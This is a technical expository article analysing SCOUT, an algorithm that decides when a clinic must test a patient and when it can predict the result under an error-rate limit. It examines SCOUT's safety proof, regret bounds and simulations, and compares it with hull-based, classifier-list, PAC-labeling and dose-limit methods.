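The requirement on the number of labels holds with high probability because SCOUT tests every patient that the oracle policy would test. The oracle policy tests a share $p^*$ of patients on average, so SCOUT collects labels at least that fast. The tests that the clinic runs for safety also supply the data that shrink the ellipsoid.

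The proof allows a failure probability of $6\delta'$ for $G$, of which $2\delta'$ covers the ellipsoid and the error rates. It adds $\delta'$ for an unlucky run of errors by the oracle policy. The total is $7\delta'$, so SCOUT sets $\delta' = \delta/7$.

When adding these up, Baharav and colleagues bound the probability of a breach given $G$ by applying Hoeffding's inequality to the oracle policy's errors, conditional on $G$. But $G$ depends on the same contexts and labels as those errors. For example, a run with many surprising labels is more likely to leave $\theta^*$ outside the ellipsoid, so knowing that $\theta^*$ stayed inside changes the probability of such a run. Given $G$, the errors may therefore not be independent, and their probabilities may exceed $\alpha_t$.

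The remedy is to bound the probability that a breach and $G$ occur together. Whenever they do, the oracle policy aimed at $\alpha_t$ has also exceeded the limit, because $W_n \le W_n^\circ$. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{breach}) &\le P(\text{breach and } G) + P(\text{not } G)\\
&\le P(W_n^\circ > \alpha n \text{ for some } n) + P(\text{not } G)\\
&\le \delta' + 6\delta' = \delta.
\end{aligned}$$

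The probability for the oracle policy is now unconditional, so the policy's errors are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies. This repair does not change the algorithm or the constants.

The safety guarantee depends only on the conditions on the ellipsoid and the error rates; the other two parts of $G$ are used to bound the number of excess tests. The probability of a breach is therefore at most $3\delta'$, or 2.1% when $\delta$ is 5%. A clinic concerned only with safety could set $\delta' = \delta/3$, but this would change the threshold little, since $\delta'$ appears only inside logarithms.

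### The version used in simulations

Baharav and colleagues changed the rule for their simulations to make it run faster and start predicting sooner. *SCOUT*, the code by Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano published with the paper, includes an example run with 10,000 patients, four measurements, a 5% limit and $\delta = 0.1$. Under the theorem's threshold, the clinic would test every patient in this run, because $\zeta_t$ alone exceeds 5% throughout.

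Some of the changes are consistent with the safety proof. The simulated clinic updates its estimate and threshold only occasionally. Reusing an old estimate and its threshold is safe on the good event because $\alpha_t$ never falls, so the old threshold already covers an oracle policy with an equal or lower target. The simulated rule also adds a bound on the individual patient's width, $B_t\sqrt{X_t^\top V_t^{-1}X_t}$, to its estimate of the threshold. The proof would still hold with this width in place of the third $b_t$, because that term only has to cover the error in this patient's score.

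Baharav and colleagues' most important change is to reduce the leading constants in the confidence bounds, including $B_t$. They chose the smaller constants once, before the runs, and SCOUT stayed within its limit in the simulations they report. But the guarantee that the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ is proved only for the original radius, so the theorem does not cover the simulated version.

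## How many extra tests caution costs

SCOUT tests every patient the oracle policy would test, and some others because it is cautious. After $T$ patients, the number of extra tests is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The number grows this slowly because the tests keep supplying labels, which shrink the corrections in the threshold $\tau_t$.

### Why the ellipsoid keeps shrinking

The largest correction is $b_t = B_t/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(V_t)}$, which bounds the error in any patient's score. The radius $B_t$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so $b_t$ shrinks toward zero if the smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix $V_t$ grows faster than $\log t$. That eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in feature space the clinic knows least about, so the clinic has to keep learning in every direction.

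The oracle policy's tests ensure this. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[XX^\top \,\big|\, |X^\top\theta^*| \le \tau^*\big],$$

the average of $xx^\top$ over the patients whom the oracle policy tests. For any direction $v$ of length 1, the average of $(v^\top X)^2$ over these patients is at least $\lambda_0$. In each even round, the oracle policy would test with probability $p^*$. On the good event, SCOUT then tests too and uses the label to estimate the separator. Each even round therefore adds at least $p^*\lambda_0$ to $v^\top V_t v$ on average, which makes about $p^*\lambda_0t/2$ after $t$ rounds.

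The actual total can fall short of this average. Each contribution lies between 0 and 1, so the shortfall grows only like $\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors, by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for data that depend on the past. A grid of directions extends the bound to all $v$ at once. Baharav and colleagues conclude that, after an initial period,

$$\lambda_{\min}(V_t) \ge \frac{p^*\lambda_0\,t}{12}.$$

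Their proof counts labelled patients instead of rounds and assumes that each one adds at least $\lambda_0$ on average. The extra patients SCOUT tests could lower that average, but counting rounds avoids the problem and gives the same linear growth.

For patients spread evenly over the unit disk and a 10% limit, $p^* = 0.69$ and $\lambda_0 = 0.105$, so the smallest eigenvalue grows by about 0.036 per round. Information grows most slowly along $\theta^*$, because the oracle policy tests only patients with small margins. An average test adds nearly three times as much information at right angles to $\theta^*$. The slow learning therefore mostly concerns the length of $\theta^*$, which the model already fixes at 1. An algorithm that used this fact could reduce $b_t$ by about 40% on the disk.

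### From shrinking corrections to √T

The safety proof showed that $\tau_t$ is high enough. Replacing the estimates by the truth in the opposite direction shows that it is not much too high. On the good event, SCOUT tests a patient only if

$$|X_t^\top\theta^*| \le \tau^*(\theta^*, P, \alpha - \gamma_t) + 5b_t + 4\varepsilon_t, \qquad \gamma_t = (\alpha - \alpha_t) + 2\zeta_t + 3b_t + 3\varepsilon_t.$$

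Most of these terms come from the corrections in SCOUT's formula. The rest appear because the estimates can be wrong by up to $\zeta_t$ and $b_t$ in the unfavourable direction.

An extra test therefore goes to a patient whose margin lies in a thin slab just above $\tau^*$. The lower part of the slab reaches from $\tau^*$ to the oracle threshold for the reduced limit $\alpha - \gamma_t$. Testing everyone in this part removes a share $\gamma_t$ of errors. Since a prediction for any of these patients would be wrong with probability at least $1/(1+e)$, they make up at most $(1+e)\gamma_t$, or $3.7\gamma_t$, of all patients. The upper part has thickness $5b_t + 4\varepsilon_t$, and the upper density bound $M$ limits how many patients it can contain. In round $t$, the probability that SCOUT runs an extra test and the good event holds is thus at most

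$$(1+e)\,\gamma_t + 2MV_{d-1}\,(5b_t + 4\varepsilon_t),$$

where $V_{d-1}$ is the volume of the unit ball in $d-1$ dimensions. Apart from the tiny grid terms, everything here shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors. Since

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\frac1{\sqrt t} \le 2\sqrt T,$$

the total is of order $\sqrt T$, again up to logarithmic factors.

On the disk with a 10% limit, $\delta = 0.1$ and SCOUT's published radius, this bound is about $22{,}000\sqrt T$ for runs of several billion patients. Testing everyone uses $0.31\,T$ extra tests, so the bound is smaller only after about 5 billion patients.

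### The published theorem

Theorem 1 of Baharav and colleagues states that SCOUT is $(\alpha,\delta)$-safe and that

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le T_0 + \tilde C\,\frac Mm\sqrt{\frac{d\,T\log(T/\delta)}{p^*\lambda_0}}.$$

Here $T_0$ is the length of an initial period whose rounds all count as extra tests in the proof, and $\tilde C$ is a constant. $M/m$ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest density of contexts in the unit ball. The product $p^*\lambda_0$ is in the denominator because it sets the rate at which the clinic learns. If this product falls to a quarter of its value, the second term doubles.

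$\tilde C$ is described in the theorem as an absolute constant, but in the proof the explicit constant is 4,992 and comes with factors that depend on $\tau^*$. These factors arise because the proof is less direct than the argument above. It first uses $m$ to bound how far the threshold rises when the limit falls, then uses $M$ to bound how many patients that rise affects, and each step makes the bound looser. On the disk with a 10% limit, lowering the limit by a small amount $\gamma$ makes the oracle policy test an additional share of about $2.8\gamma$ of patients, while the proof's two steps together give an upper bound of about $2{,}750\gamma$.

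The initial period is also very long. On the disk, the published bound on the threshold applies only when the reduction in the limit is below about 0.0025. In the proof, that reduction is $3\zeta_t + 6b_t$, which takes roughly three trillion patients to become small enough. Even without $T_0$ and the $\tau^*$ factors, the constant 4,992 keeps the bound above what testing everyone would require until about 200 billion patients. The theorem establishes the rate of growth, but a clinic can't use it to budget for tests.

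### More measurements

The number of measurements $d$ appears under the square root in the bound because the separator has $d$ entries to estimate. It also affects the bound through $\lambda_0$, since contexts of length at most 1 can vary less in each direction when there are more directions. If a clinic tests everyone and its patients are spread evenly over the unit ball, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^\top$ is $1/(d+2)$.

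Baharav and colleagues say that $\lambda_0$ is at least of order $1/d$, which would make the regret grow like $d\sqrt T$, as in linear bandits. The bound they actually prove is

$$\lambda_0 \ge \frac{m\,V_d\,(\tau^*)^{d+2}}{p^*(d+2)}.$$

The factor $(\tau^*)^{d+2}$ falls exponentially with $d$ when $\tau^*$ stays the same. For uniform patients and a 10% limit, the values are:

| Measurements | Actual $\lambda_0$ | Guaranteed $\lambda_0$ |
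|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 0.039 | 0.000006 |

The guarantee is weak because the proof counts only the patients whose contexts lie within $\tau^*$ of the origin. The oracle policy tests all of these patients, since a patient's margin cannot exceed the length of their context. With eight measurements, however, they make up 0.03% of all patients, while the oracle policy tests 73%.

When Baharav and colleagues substitute this guarantee into the theorem, the regret bound becomes

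$$O\left(d\sqrt{\frac{T\log(T/\delta)}{(\tau^*)^{d+2}}}\right).$$

They describe this as linear in $d$, but the denominator multiplies the bound by about 150 when $d = 8$, compared with 3 when $d = 2$. For uniformly distributed patients, the linear dependence does seem right. With a 10% limit, $\lambda_0$ approaches about $0.44/d$ as $d$ grows, because the oracle policy then tests the 80% of patients with the smallest margins. The lemma doesn't establish whether the dependence is linear for other distributions.

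### Runs in which the bounds fail

Regret is an expected value over all runs, but the proof bounds the number of extra tests only when the good event holds. That event can fail with probability up to $6\delta/7$, and the proof doesn't rule out that the clinic then tests everyone. A bound on the expected number of extra tests must therefore include a term for these failures, which is at most $\delta T$. With $\delta$ fixed at 5%, $\delta T$ is 50,000 tests for a million patients, and it grows in proportion to $T$.

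A clinic that knows $T$ in advance, as SCOUT already requires, can avoid this by choosing a smaller $\delta$. With $\delta = 1/\sqrt T$, the addition is at most $\sqrt T$, and $\log(T/\delta)$ becomes $1.5\log T$, which hardly changes the main term. But if $\delta$ shrinks exponentially in $T$, $\log(T/\delta)$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound becomes linear, although Baharav and colleagues remark that such a $\delta$ would not change the regret.

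The allowance for failure can also make regret misleadingly low. Suppose a clinic tosses a biased coin before it opens. With probability $\delta/2$ it tests nobody, and otherwise it runs SCOUT with failure probability $\delta/2$. The clinic is still $(\alpha,\delta)$-safe. The coin saves about $\delta p^*T/2$ tests on average. If SCOUT's expected excess is of order $\sqrt T$, these savings outgrow it, and the regret is negative for large enough $T$.

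Baharav and colleagues prove no lower bound matching SCOUT's rate, which they call "order optimal" in the paper's discussion. For a fixed $\delta$, no such bound can hold under their definition of regret, because of the coin toss. A lower bound would need $\delta$ to shrink with $T$, or some other way to exclude policies like the coin toss.

For a policy that doesn't exploit failures in this way, an excess of order $\sqrt T$ looks hard to avoid. For example, a clinic might know $\theta^*$ and $P$ and have a million patients on the disk, with a 10% limit. It never sees which of its predictions are wrong, so it cannot correct for bad luck. Label noise alone gives its number of errors a standard deviation of about 260. To stay within the limit at the end of 95% of runs, the clinic has to aim for about 430 fewer errors than the oracle policy, which takes about 1,200 extra tests. Both the reduction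 in errors and the number of extra tests grow like $\sqrt T$. This argument depends on label noise, and without that noise the excess can grow as slowly as $\log T$. The argument is also no reason to think that SCOUT's dependence on $d$, $p^*$ or $\lambda_0$ is the best possible.

### When SCOUT first predicts

A real clinic first needs to know how long it must test everyone. We can calculate this for patients spread evenly over the unit disk, with a 10% limit and $\delta = 0.1$. The published constants are $\delta' = \delta/7 = 1/70$ and $\kappa = 6$, the upper bound that Baharav and colleagues use for the curvature constant.

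1. Until the first prediction, the clinic tests everyone and uses the labels from even rounds to estimate the separator, so it has $t/2$ labels for this purpose.
2. Each of these patients adds 1/4 to the design matrix in every direction on average. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore about $t/8$.
3. The radius is
$$B_t = 12\left(1 + \sqrt{\log 70 + 4\log\Big(1 + \frac{t}{24}\Big)}\right),$$
which gives $b_t \approx B_t/\sqrt{t/8}$.
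4. The target error rate is $\alpha_t - \zeta_t - 2b_t - \varepsilon_t$. The clinic finds the smallest threshold that meets this target and adds $3b_t + \varepsilon_t$.
5. Since no margin exceeds 1, the clinic can predict only once the result is below 1.

At 52.3 million patients, $B_t = 107$ and $b_t = 0.0418$. Together, $\alpha - \alpha_t$ and $\zeta_t$ reduce the target by 0.15 percentage points, and $2b_t$ reduces it by another 8.37, to 1.49%. A threshold of 0.875 meets this target. Adding $3b_t = 0.125$ raises the threshold to 1.00, so the first prediction comes shortly afterwards.

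The next table shows how the rule develops if the estimates are exactly right. After the first prediction, the calculation accounts for the smallest eigenvalue growing more slowly, because the clinic no longer tests patients with large margins.

| Patients | $b_t$ | Target | Threshold $\tau_t$ | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.091 | −8.5% | none | 100% |
| 40 million | 0.047 | 0.3% | 1.09 | 100% |
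| 52 million | 0.042 | 1.5% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 million | 0.032 | 3.6% | 0.87 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.013 | 7.3% | 0.69 | 80% |

The oracle policy tests 69%. Using the exact curvature constant, 5.09, instead of 6 brings the first prediction forward to about 37 million patients. (The earlier figure of 38 million used this value with $\delta = 0.05$.)

Almost all of the delay comes from the ellipsoid. Because $b_t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, halving the radius cuts the wait for the first prediction to roughly a quarter, as long as the other corrections remain small. So the loose constants in $B_t$, which don't affect the $\sqrt T$ rate, determine whether a clinic would ever skip a test.

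### The simulations

Baharav and colleagues also ran SCOUT on simulated patients in three settings: two measurements with a 5% limit, two with a 10% limit, and eight with a 10% limit. For each, they plotted the share of patients tested, the number of excess tests and the share of wrong outputs over time.

In all three settings, SCOUT's error share started far below the limit, rose towards it and never exceeded it, unlike the oracle policy's. The number of excess tests grew more slowly than the number of patients. Baharav and colleagues report that SCOUT converged fastest when $p^*$ was large, which fits the theorem because a higher test rate supplies more labels.

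However, the simulated algorithm differs from the one in the theorem. It updates its estimates less often, uses a width for each patient, skips the projection, and uses smaller constants in the confidence bounds. The safety proof does not cover these smaller constants, but a simulation of ordinary length needs them, and they have to be much smaller. In the earlier example of the disk with a 10% limit and $\delta = 0.1$, the radius would have to fall from 76 to about 0.34 for the clinic to make any prediction by its 10,000th patient, with every other correction as published. An ellipsoid that small would contain $\theta^*$ in only about 1% of runs. A simulation that reaches predictions quickly therefore has to relax the other corrections as well, or combine them differently.

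The simulations support the basic design, a threshold that starts high and falls as data accumulate. It can keep the error share below the limit while saving tests, at least when the labels follow the logistic model. The results also suggest that the published constants are far more cautious than these settings require, but there is no proof that the smaller constants would be safe for another distribution of patients. The simulations also don't check the theorem's safety guarantee, because SCOUT with its published constants would have tested everyone for tens of millions of rounds and made no errors.

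The plots are also a coarse check on a small failure probability. Baharav and colleagues' published code draws bands from the 10th to the 90th percentile of runs, so one run in ten can lie above the upper edge at any given time. The band can therefore stay below $\alpha$ even if more than 5% of runs exceed $\alpha$. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs exceed $\alpha$ requires at least 59 runs, with none exceeding it.

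All three experiments use synthetic data. The code can also run SCOUT on a clinic's own records if every patient has a known label. It fits a separator to the full dataset to serve as the oracle, then runs SCOUT on the patients in several random orders. This would show how well the rule works when labels don't follow the logistic model exactly, but shuffling the patients removes any change over time, such as the course of an epidemic. In their conference talk, Baharav and colleagues listed an application to malaria screening as ongoing work.

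## What changes when the assumptions are relaxed

SCOUT's guarantees assume that tests are exact, that labels follow the logistic model, that patients arrive independently from one distribution, and that the oracle policy tests some patients. If the oracle policy tests nobody, SCOUT stays safe, but its bound on excess tests no longer holds. If any other assumption fails, so does the safety proof.

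### Tests that are sometimes wrong

The safety proof assumes that SCOUT makes no errors on the patients it tests. If the laboratory instead reports the wrong result for a random 2% of patients, every output is wrong with probability at least 2%, since predictions are wrong at least 27% of the time. A single error among the first 19 patients breaches a 5% limit, and an error among them has probability at least $1 - 0.98^{19}$, or about 32%. So no algorithm, even one that tests everyone, can be $(\alpha,\delta)$-safe with $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$.

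The clinic could apply the limit only from some later round and count test errors toward it. Replacing a test with a prediction then adds $e(x) - 0.02$ expected errors, where $e(x)$ is the chance that the prediction is wrong and 0.02 is the chance that the test is wrong. The best rule is still a threshold on the margin. On the disk with a 10% limit, the oracle policy would test 73% of patients instead of 69%.

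Wrong results also bias the estimated separator. A patient with score $u$ now tests positive with probability $0.02 + 0.96\,\mu(u)$, which rises more slowly than the logistic curve. The estimate is therefore about 4% too short, and the ellipsoid eventually excludes $\theta^*$. This bias does not reduce safety, because the clinic underestimates margins and so tests more. A test that misses many sick people but rarely misdiagnoses healthy ones can also tilt the estimated boundary, which could lead to wrong predictions.

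### A model that is wrong where the clinic no longer looks

The proof that the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$ requires the noise $y - \mu(x^\top\theta^*)$ to average zero for every context. If no separator gives the right probabilities, the noise terms no longer cancel out, and their sum can grow in proportion to the number of labels. The proof requires the sum to grow no faster than the square root of that number, up to logarithmic factors.

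Suppose a clinic measures only temperature. Most patients have a moderately high temperature, coded as 0.5, and the logistic model with $\theta = 1$ describes them correctly. The rest have a very high temperature, coded as 1, and most of them have influenza instead of the disease in question.

| Temperature | Share of patients | Actually sick | Model's estimate while everyone is tested | Model's estimate long after predictions begin |
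|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 62% | 54% | 62% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 57% | 73% |

While the clinic tests everyone, the best-fitting value of $\theta$ is about 0.29. Under this value, predicting "sick" for all patients with a very high temperature should be wrong for 43% of them, or 8.6% of all patients. That is below the 10% limit, so SCOUT starts making these predictions once its corrections are small enough. But the predictions are actually wrong 60% of the time, so the error rate across all patients approaches 12%.

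After that, the clinic gets labels only from patients with a moderately high temperature. The estimate moves towards 1 and the ellipsoid shrinks around it. The clinic now expects an error share of 5.4%. The additional data have made the clinic more confident, but have made its estimate for the untested patients worse.

The clinic could have noticed the problem while it was still testing everyone, because only 40% of patients with a very high temperature were sick, while the model predicted 57%. SCOUT does not make this comparison, but it could check the model against its unused labels from odd rounds.

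Later, the clinic could test a few randomly chosen patients for whom it would otherwise predict. About 50 such tests would distinguish an error rate of 60% from the expected 27%. If the clinic ran these tests with probability $1/\sqrt t$ in round $t$, they would add at most $2\sqrt T$ tests on average, so the number of excess tests could still grow like $\sqrt T$.

### Patients who change over time

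The ellipsoid remains valid for any sequence of patients whose labels follow the logistic model, but other parts of the proof need independent arrivals. SCOUT uses past contexts to estimate how often a threshold will produce errors, and these estimates fail if future patients differ from past ones. The comparison with the oracle policy also assumes that the policy's chance of error in round $t$ is at most $\alpha_t$, which holds only for the original mix of patients.

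Suppose a clinic on the disk has seen a million patients, its corrections are negligible, and its error share is 10%, the limit. The next 100,000 patients all have a margin of 0.9. The clinic predicts for each of them and is wrong 28.9% of the time, which raises its error share to 11.7%. Including their contexts in the estimated distribution raises the threshold only from 0.575 to about 0.63, still below their margin. The new patients are easier to predict than the old ones, but they push the clinic over the limit because none of them are borderline. It had stayed within the limit by testing borderline patients, which ensured that it got them right.

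Baharav and colleagues want to explore whether tools for online calibration could extend SCOUT to changing or adversarial contexts. For safety alone, there is a simpler solution. The clinic can keep a running total of its worst-case chances of error and predict for a new patient only if the total stays within

$$\sum_{s\le n,\ Z_s = 0}\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(|X_s^\top\hat\theta_s| - w_s(X_s)\big)} \ \le\ n\,\alpha_n.$$

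Here $\hat\theta_s$ is the centre of the ellipsoid, $w_s$ is the width, and the clinic considers only patients whose margin exceeds the width. If the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, each term is at least the true chance of error. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then shows that, with high probability, the number of errors exceeds the sum of these chances by no more than the allowance that SCOUT includes in $\alpha_n$. Since $n\alpha_n$ never decreases, the clinic can always stay within the total by testing.

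This rule requires no assumption about how patients arrive, but it has no bound on excess tests. An adversary can make the number of excess tests grow in proportion to $T$, as the noise-free case below shows.

### When the oracle policy never tests

If predicting for everyone already meets the limit, then $p^* = 0$. The oracle policy's tests then don't guarantee that SCOUT gets labels, so the proof no longer shows that the ellipsoid shrinks, and the regret bound becomes infinite. Baharav and colleagues leave open whether a learner can stay safe while finding out quickly enough that testing is unnecessary.

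In their model, this happens only when the limit is very lenient; on the disk, for example, it must be at least 39.7%. A longer separator would allow more accurate predictions and make the case realistic.

SCOUT still learns when $p^* = 0$. Its threshold includes $3b_t$, where $b_t$ bounds the error in any patient's score, so it keeps testing patients near the boundary. These patients provide little information about the length of the separator, so $b_t$ shrinks slowly. On the disk with a limit above 39.7%, a rough calculation suggests that $b_t$ falls like $t^{-1/5}$ and that the number of excess tests grows like $T^{4/5}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ in the usual case.

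### Labels without noise

If the context fully determines the label, a learner can avoid all errors without estimating probabilities. Réveillard and colleagues study a customer-support system that answers questions or passes them to a human expert. A language model turns each question into a vector, and each possible answer corresponds to an unknown region of the vector space. The system gains reward for a correct answer, loses some for calling the expert, and loses at least as much for a wrong answer. It gets no feedback on its own answers.

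The Conservative Hull-based Classifier (CHC) assumes that each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. For each label, CHC keeps the questions to which the expert gave that label. The convex hull of these points, the smallest convex set containing them, must then lie inside the true region. If a new question falls in one of the hulls, CHC outputs that hull's label. Otherwise it calls the expert. It never makes an error, and it does not have to construct the hulls, because a linear program can check whether a point is inside one.

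With a single measurement, the hulls are intervals. Suppose the expert has labelled patients at 0.2 and 0.5 as healthy and patients at 0.7 and 0.9 as sick. CHC predicts "healthy" between 0.2 and 0.5 and "sick" between 0.7 and 0.9, and it calls the expert for patients at 0.1 and 0.6. If the clinic knew that a single cut-off separates the healthy from the sick, it could already conclude that the patient at 0.1 is healthy, but the patient at 0.6 could still be either. A rule that tests only when the remaining classifiers disagree would therefore call the expert only for the patient at 0.6. Réveillard and colleagues describe CHC as approximating such a rule with less computation.

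The number of expert calls grows very slowly. If $n$ random points fall in an interval, the part outside their hull has an average probability of $2/(n+1)$. Summing over all $T$ rounds gives at most $2K\ln(T+1)$ calls for $K$ labels. With two labels, that is at most about 37 calls in the first 10,000 cases and 55 in the first million. In the worst case, no algorithm can make the number of calls grow more slowly than $\log T$.

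If the density of cases in a cube with $d \ge 2$ dimensions lies between two positive constants, the bound grows like $\log^d T$. When the cases are uniformly distributed in a square and a line divides the square into two rectangles, the leading term is $2.7\ln^2 T$, or about 510 calls in a million rounds.

In high dimensions, a hull of random points covers almost none of the space until the number of points is exponential in $d$. Text vectors often have a thousand dimensions or more, so CHC would call the expert nearly every time. Réveillard and colleagues therefore propose a variant, the Generalized Hull-based Classifier, which answers when a question is much closer to one hull than to any other. It can make errors, and they prove no bound on its regret.

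They tested this variant on Quora questions that fall into 1,103 groups, each with its own answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an expert call and −10 for a wrong answer. The variant had lower regret than three alternatives, including one that assigns each question to the nearest group centre. However, they tried a range of thresholds for the variant and chose the best one after seeing the results, which a system learning online could not do. The best thresholds were also high, so the system often answered questions outside all the hulls. The experiment supports using hulls as a guide but does not test the zero-error guarantee.

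CHC's guarantee depends on every expert label being correct. In the example with one measurement, if the expert labelled a healthy patient at 0.3 "sick", the "sick" hull would expand to span 0.3 to 0.9. It would then overlap the "healthy" hull and cover healthy patients.

The bound on expert calls also depends on cases arriving independently. Suppose an adversary picks a cut-off between 0 and 1 by tossing a coin for each binary digit, then sends cases in the order of a binary search. The first case is at 0.5, the next at 0.25 or 0.75, and so on, always in the middle of the interval that contains the cut-off. Even if the learner knows every earlier label, both values of the next label are equally likely. In every round, the learner must either call the expert or make a prediction that is wrong with probability 1/2. To keep its expected share of errors within 5%, it can predict for at most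 10% of cases and must call the expert for the rest, however many cases arrive, whereas a learner that knew the cut-off would need no expert calls.

The query rules of Dekel and colleagues have regret bounds against adversaries, but these bounds are for noisy linear labels, where choosing the wrong side adds only the margin to the regret. In the binary search, the margins shrink towards zero, so under that noise model the wrong choice would soon add almost nothing. With noise-free labels, the wrong choice is a full error however close the case is to the cut-off.

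### Choosing from a list of classifiers

Gangrade and colleagues do not assume a model of the labels. Their learner has a list of $K$ classifiers, each of which can either predict or abstain on a given case. An adversary may choose both the cases and the labels. The learner's benchmark is the classifier that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes over the whole run. Such a classifier always exists, because the list includes one that abstains on everything.

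Their algorithm is the "versioned uniform explorer", or VUE. It works as follows:

1. VUE keeps every classifier that it has not yet caught making a mistake.
2. If all of these give the same output for a new case, VUE follows them. The output cannot be a mistake, because the error-free classifier is among them.
3. If they disagree, VUE abstains with probability $p$ and sees the true label. It then removes every classifier that predicted a different one.
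4. Otherwise it outputs a label that one of the remaining classifiers predicts.

Since VUE checks a random share $p$ of the disagreements, a classifier is unlikely to make many more than $1/p$ mistakes before VUE catches it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total number of mistakes is at most

$$\frac{9K}{p}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta},$$

and the number of excess abstentions is at most

$$pT + \sqrt{2p(1-p)T\ln\frac2\delta} + 2\ln\frac2\delta.$$

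For ten classifiers, a million cases, $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.011$, this allows about 49,000 mistakes and 11,300 excess abstentions. Lowering $p$ reduces the abstentions but allows more mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. In the worst case, if mistakes grow like $T^\mu$, excess abstentions must grow at least like $T^{1-\mu}$, even when the cases are independent.

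In this example, mistakes make up less than 5% of all cases by the end. But they could all occur among the first 100,000 cases, so VUE does not meet SCOUT's requirement to stay within the limit at every round.

The comparison with an error-free classifier also suits some problems much better than others. It works well for a device that classifies easy images itself and sends hard ones to a large model, if some classifier on the list never errs on the easy ones. It works poorly with SCOUT's logistic labels, where a classifier that predicts for 20 patients has at most a 0.2% chance of getting them all right. Over a long run, only classifiers that predict for almost nobody remain error-free, so VUE would eventually remove the others and test nearly everyone.

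### Using a given model's uncertainty scores

Many organisations already have a model that predicts labels and gives an uncertainty for each, and want to know which predictions they can use. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, solve this problem for a fixed dataset in which each item has a predicted label and an uncertainty score $U_i$. The user wants the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset to be at most $\alpha$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

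Let $L(u)$ be the share of all items that have a score of at most $u$ and a wrong prediction. Experts first label a random sample, which gives an upper confidence bound $\hat L(u)$ for each score. The method then finds

$$\hat u = \min\{U_i : \hat L(U_i) > \alpha\},$$

sends every item with a score of $\hat u$ or more to the experts, and uses the model's predictions for the rest.

To see why this works, let $u^*$ be the smallest score at which the true share $L(u^*)$ exceeds $\alpha$. Using predictions only for items with scores below $u^*$ keeps the error share within the limit. The method can fail only if $\hat u$ is above $u^*$, which requires $\hat L(u^*)$ to be at most $\alpha$ even though $L(u^*)$ is larger. With a valid confidence bound, this happens with probability at most $\delta$. Because $L(u)$ never falls as $u$ rises, the proof needs the bound to hold only at $u^*$, whereas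 SCOUT's proof has to cover a huge grid of separators and thresholds.

With a random sample of 500 expert labels, a 5% limit on wrong labels and $\delta = 0.05$, a bound based on the normal approximation lets the user accept predictions until about 3.6% of all items have wrong labels. The remaining 1.4 percentage points or so allow for sampling error.

Poor uncertainty scores don't affect the guarantee, but the user then needs more expert labels. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case with two groups of items, where the model assigns low uncertainty to the group it always gets wrong and high uncertainty to the group it always gets right. Except in trivial cases, experts then have to label the entire group that the model got right. To reduce this unnecessary labeling, Candès and colleagues use some expert labels to correct the scores within groups.

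This method would have avoided the problem with very high temperatures, because a random sample would include such patients and reveal how often the predictions were wrong. But it needs the whole dataset in advance, and a clinic has to give each patient an answer on arrival. Its guarantee also limits the error share only over the whole dataset, so the share could be higher at earlier points.

### Separate limits for the sick and the healthy

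A clinic may want to limit missed diagnoses more strictly than false alarms. Baharav and colleagues suggest splitting SCOUT's error rate by type of wrong prediction and choosing a threshold for each type. This looks straightforward if both limits are shares of all patients. But if the clinic wants to miss at most 5% of *sick* patients, it also has to estimate how many patients are sick, including those it never tested.

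Kalan and colleagues study limits of this second kind, but for a learner that starts with $n$ labelled cases drawn independently from one distribution. The learner chooses a region for each class from a given family. The "sick" region must contain all but a share $\alpha_1$ of sick patients, and the "healthy" region all but a share $\alpha_0$ of healthy ones. The learner abstains where the regions overlap, and aims to make that overlap as small as possible.

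Their method picks the pair of regions with the smallest overlap in the sample, while allowing each error rate to exceed its limit slightly. Let $D$ be the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of points that its regions can divide in every possible way. With high probability, the abstention rate is above the best possible one by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{D\log(en) + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

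No learner can improve on the order $\sqrt{D/n}$ in the worst case, even if it may use randomness and exceed the limits slightly.

How far the error rate for a class can exceed its limit depends on the number of labelled cases from that class. If 200 of 10,000 patients are sick, the bound on this excess is about 5.5 times as large for the sick as for the healthy. The clinic therefore has less control over missed diagnoses, which are usually the more serious errors, than over false alarms.

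Randomising can keep the average error within the limit even if the learned region's error might exceed it. Suppose the limit is 5% and the learned region might miss up to 6% of sick patients. If the learner uses this region with probability 5/6 and otherwise uses one that contains everybody, the average error is at most 5%.

These results show that separate limits need not slow learning, apart from the difficulty of controlling errors in a rare class. They do not solve the clinic's original problem, in which the learner sees labels only for the patients it chooses to test.

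### A limit on each decision

An average limit allows a clinic to make a very risky decision for one patient if it is careful with the others. Dragazis and Pacchiano, two of SCOUT's three authors, limit the harm from each decision in a related problem. A doctor chooses a dose $a$ between 0 and 1 for each patient, then observes the benefit and the toxicity. The toxicity is

$$C = g(a)\,(x^\top\omega + \xi),$$

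where $\omega$ is an unknown vector of weights, $\xi$ is noise, and $g$ is a known function that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose. A larger dose therefore increases both the average toxicity and its variability. The benefit has the same form with different weights.

The doctor wants the toxicity that each patient actually experiences to stay below a limit $L$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the noise is $R$-sub-Gaussian, it is enough to choose a dose with

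$$g(a)\Big(x^\top\omega + R\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big) \le L.$$

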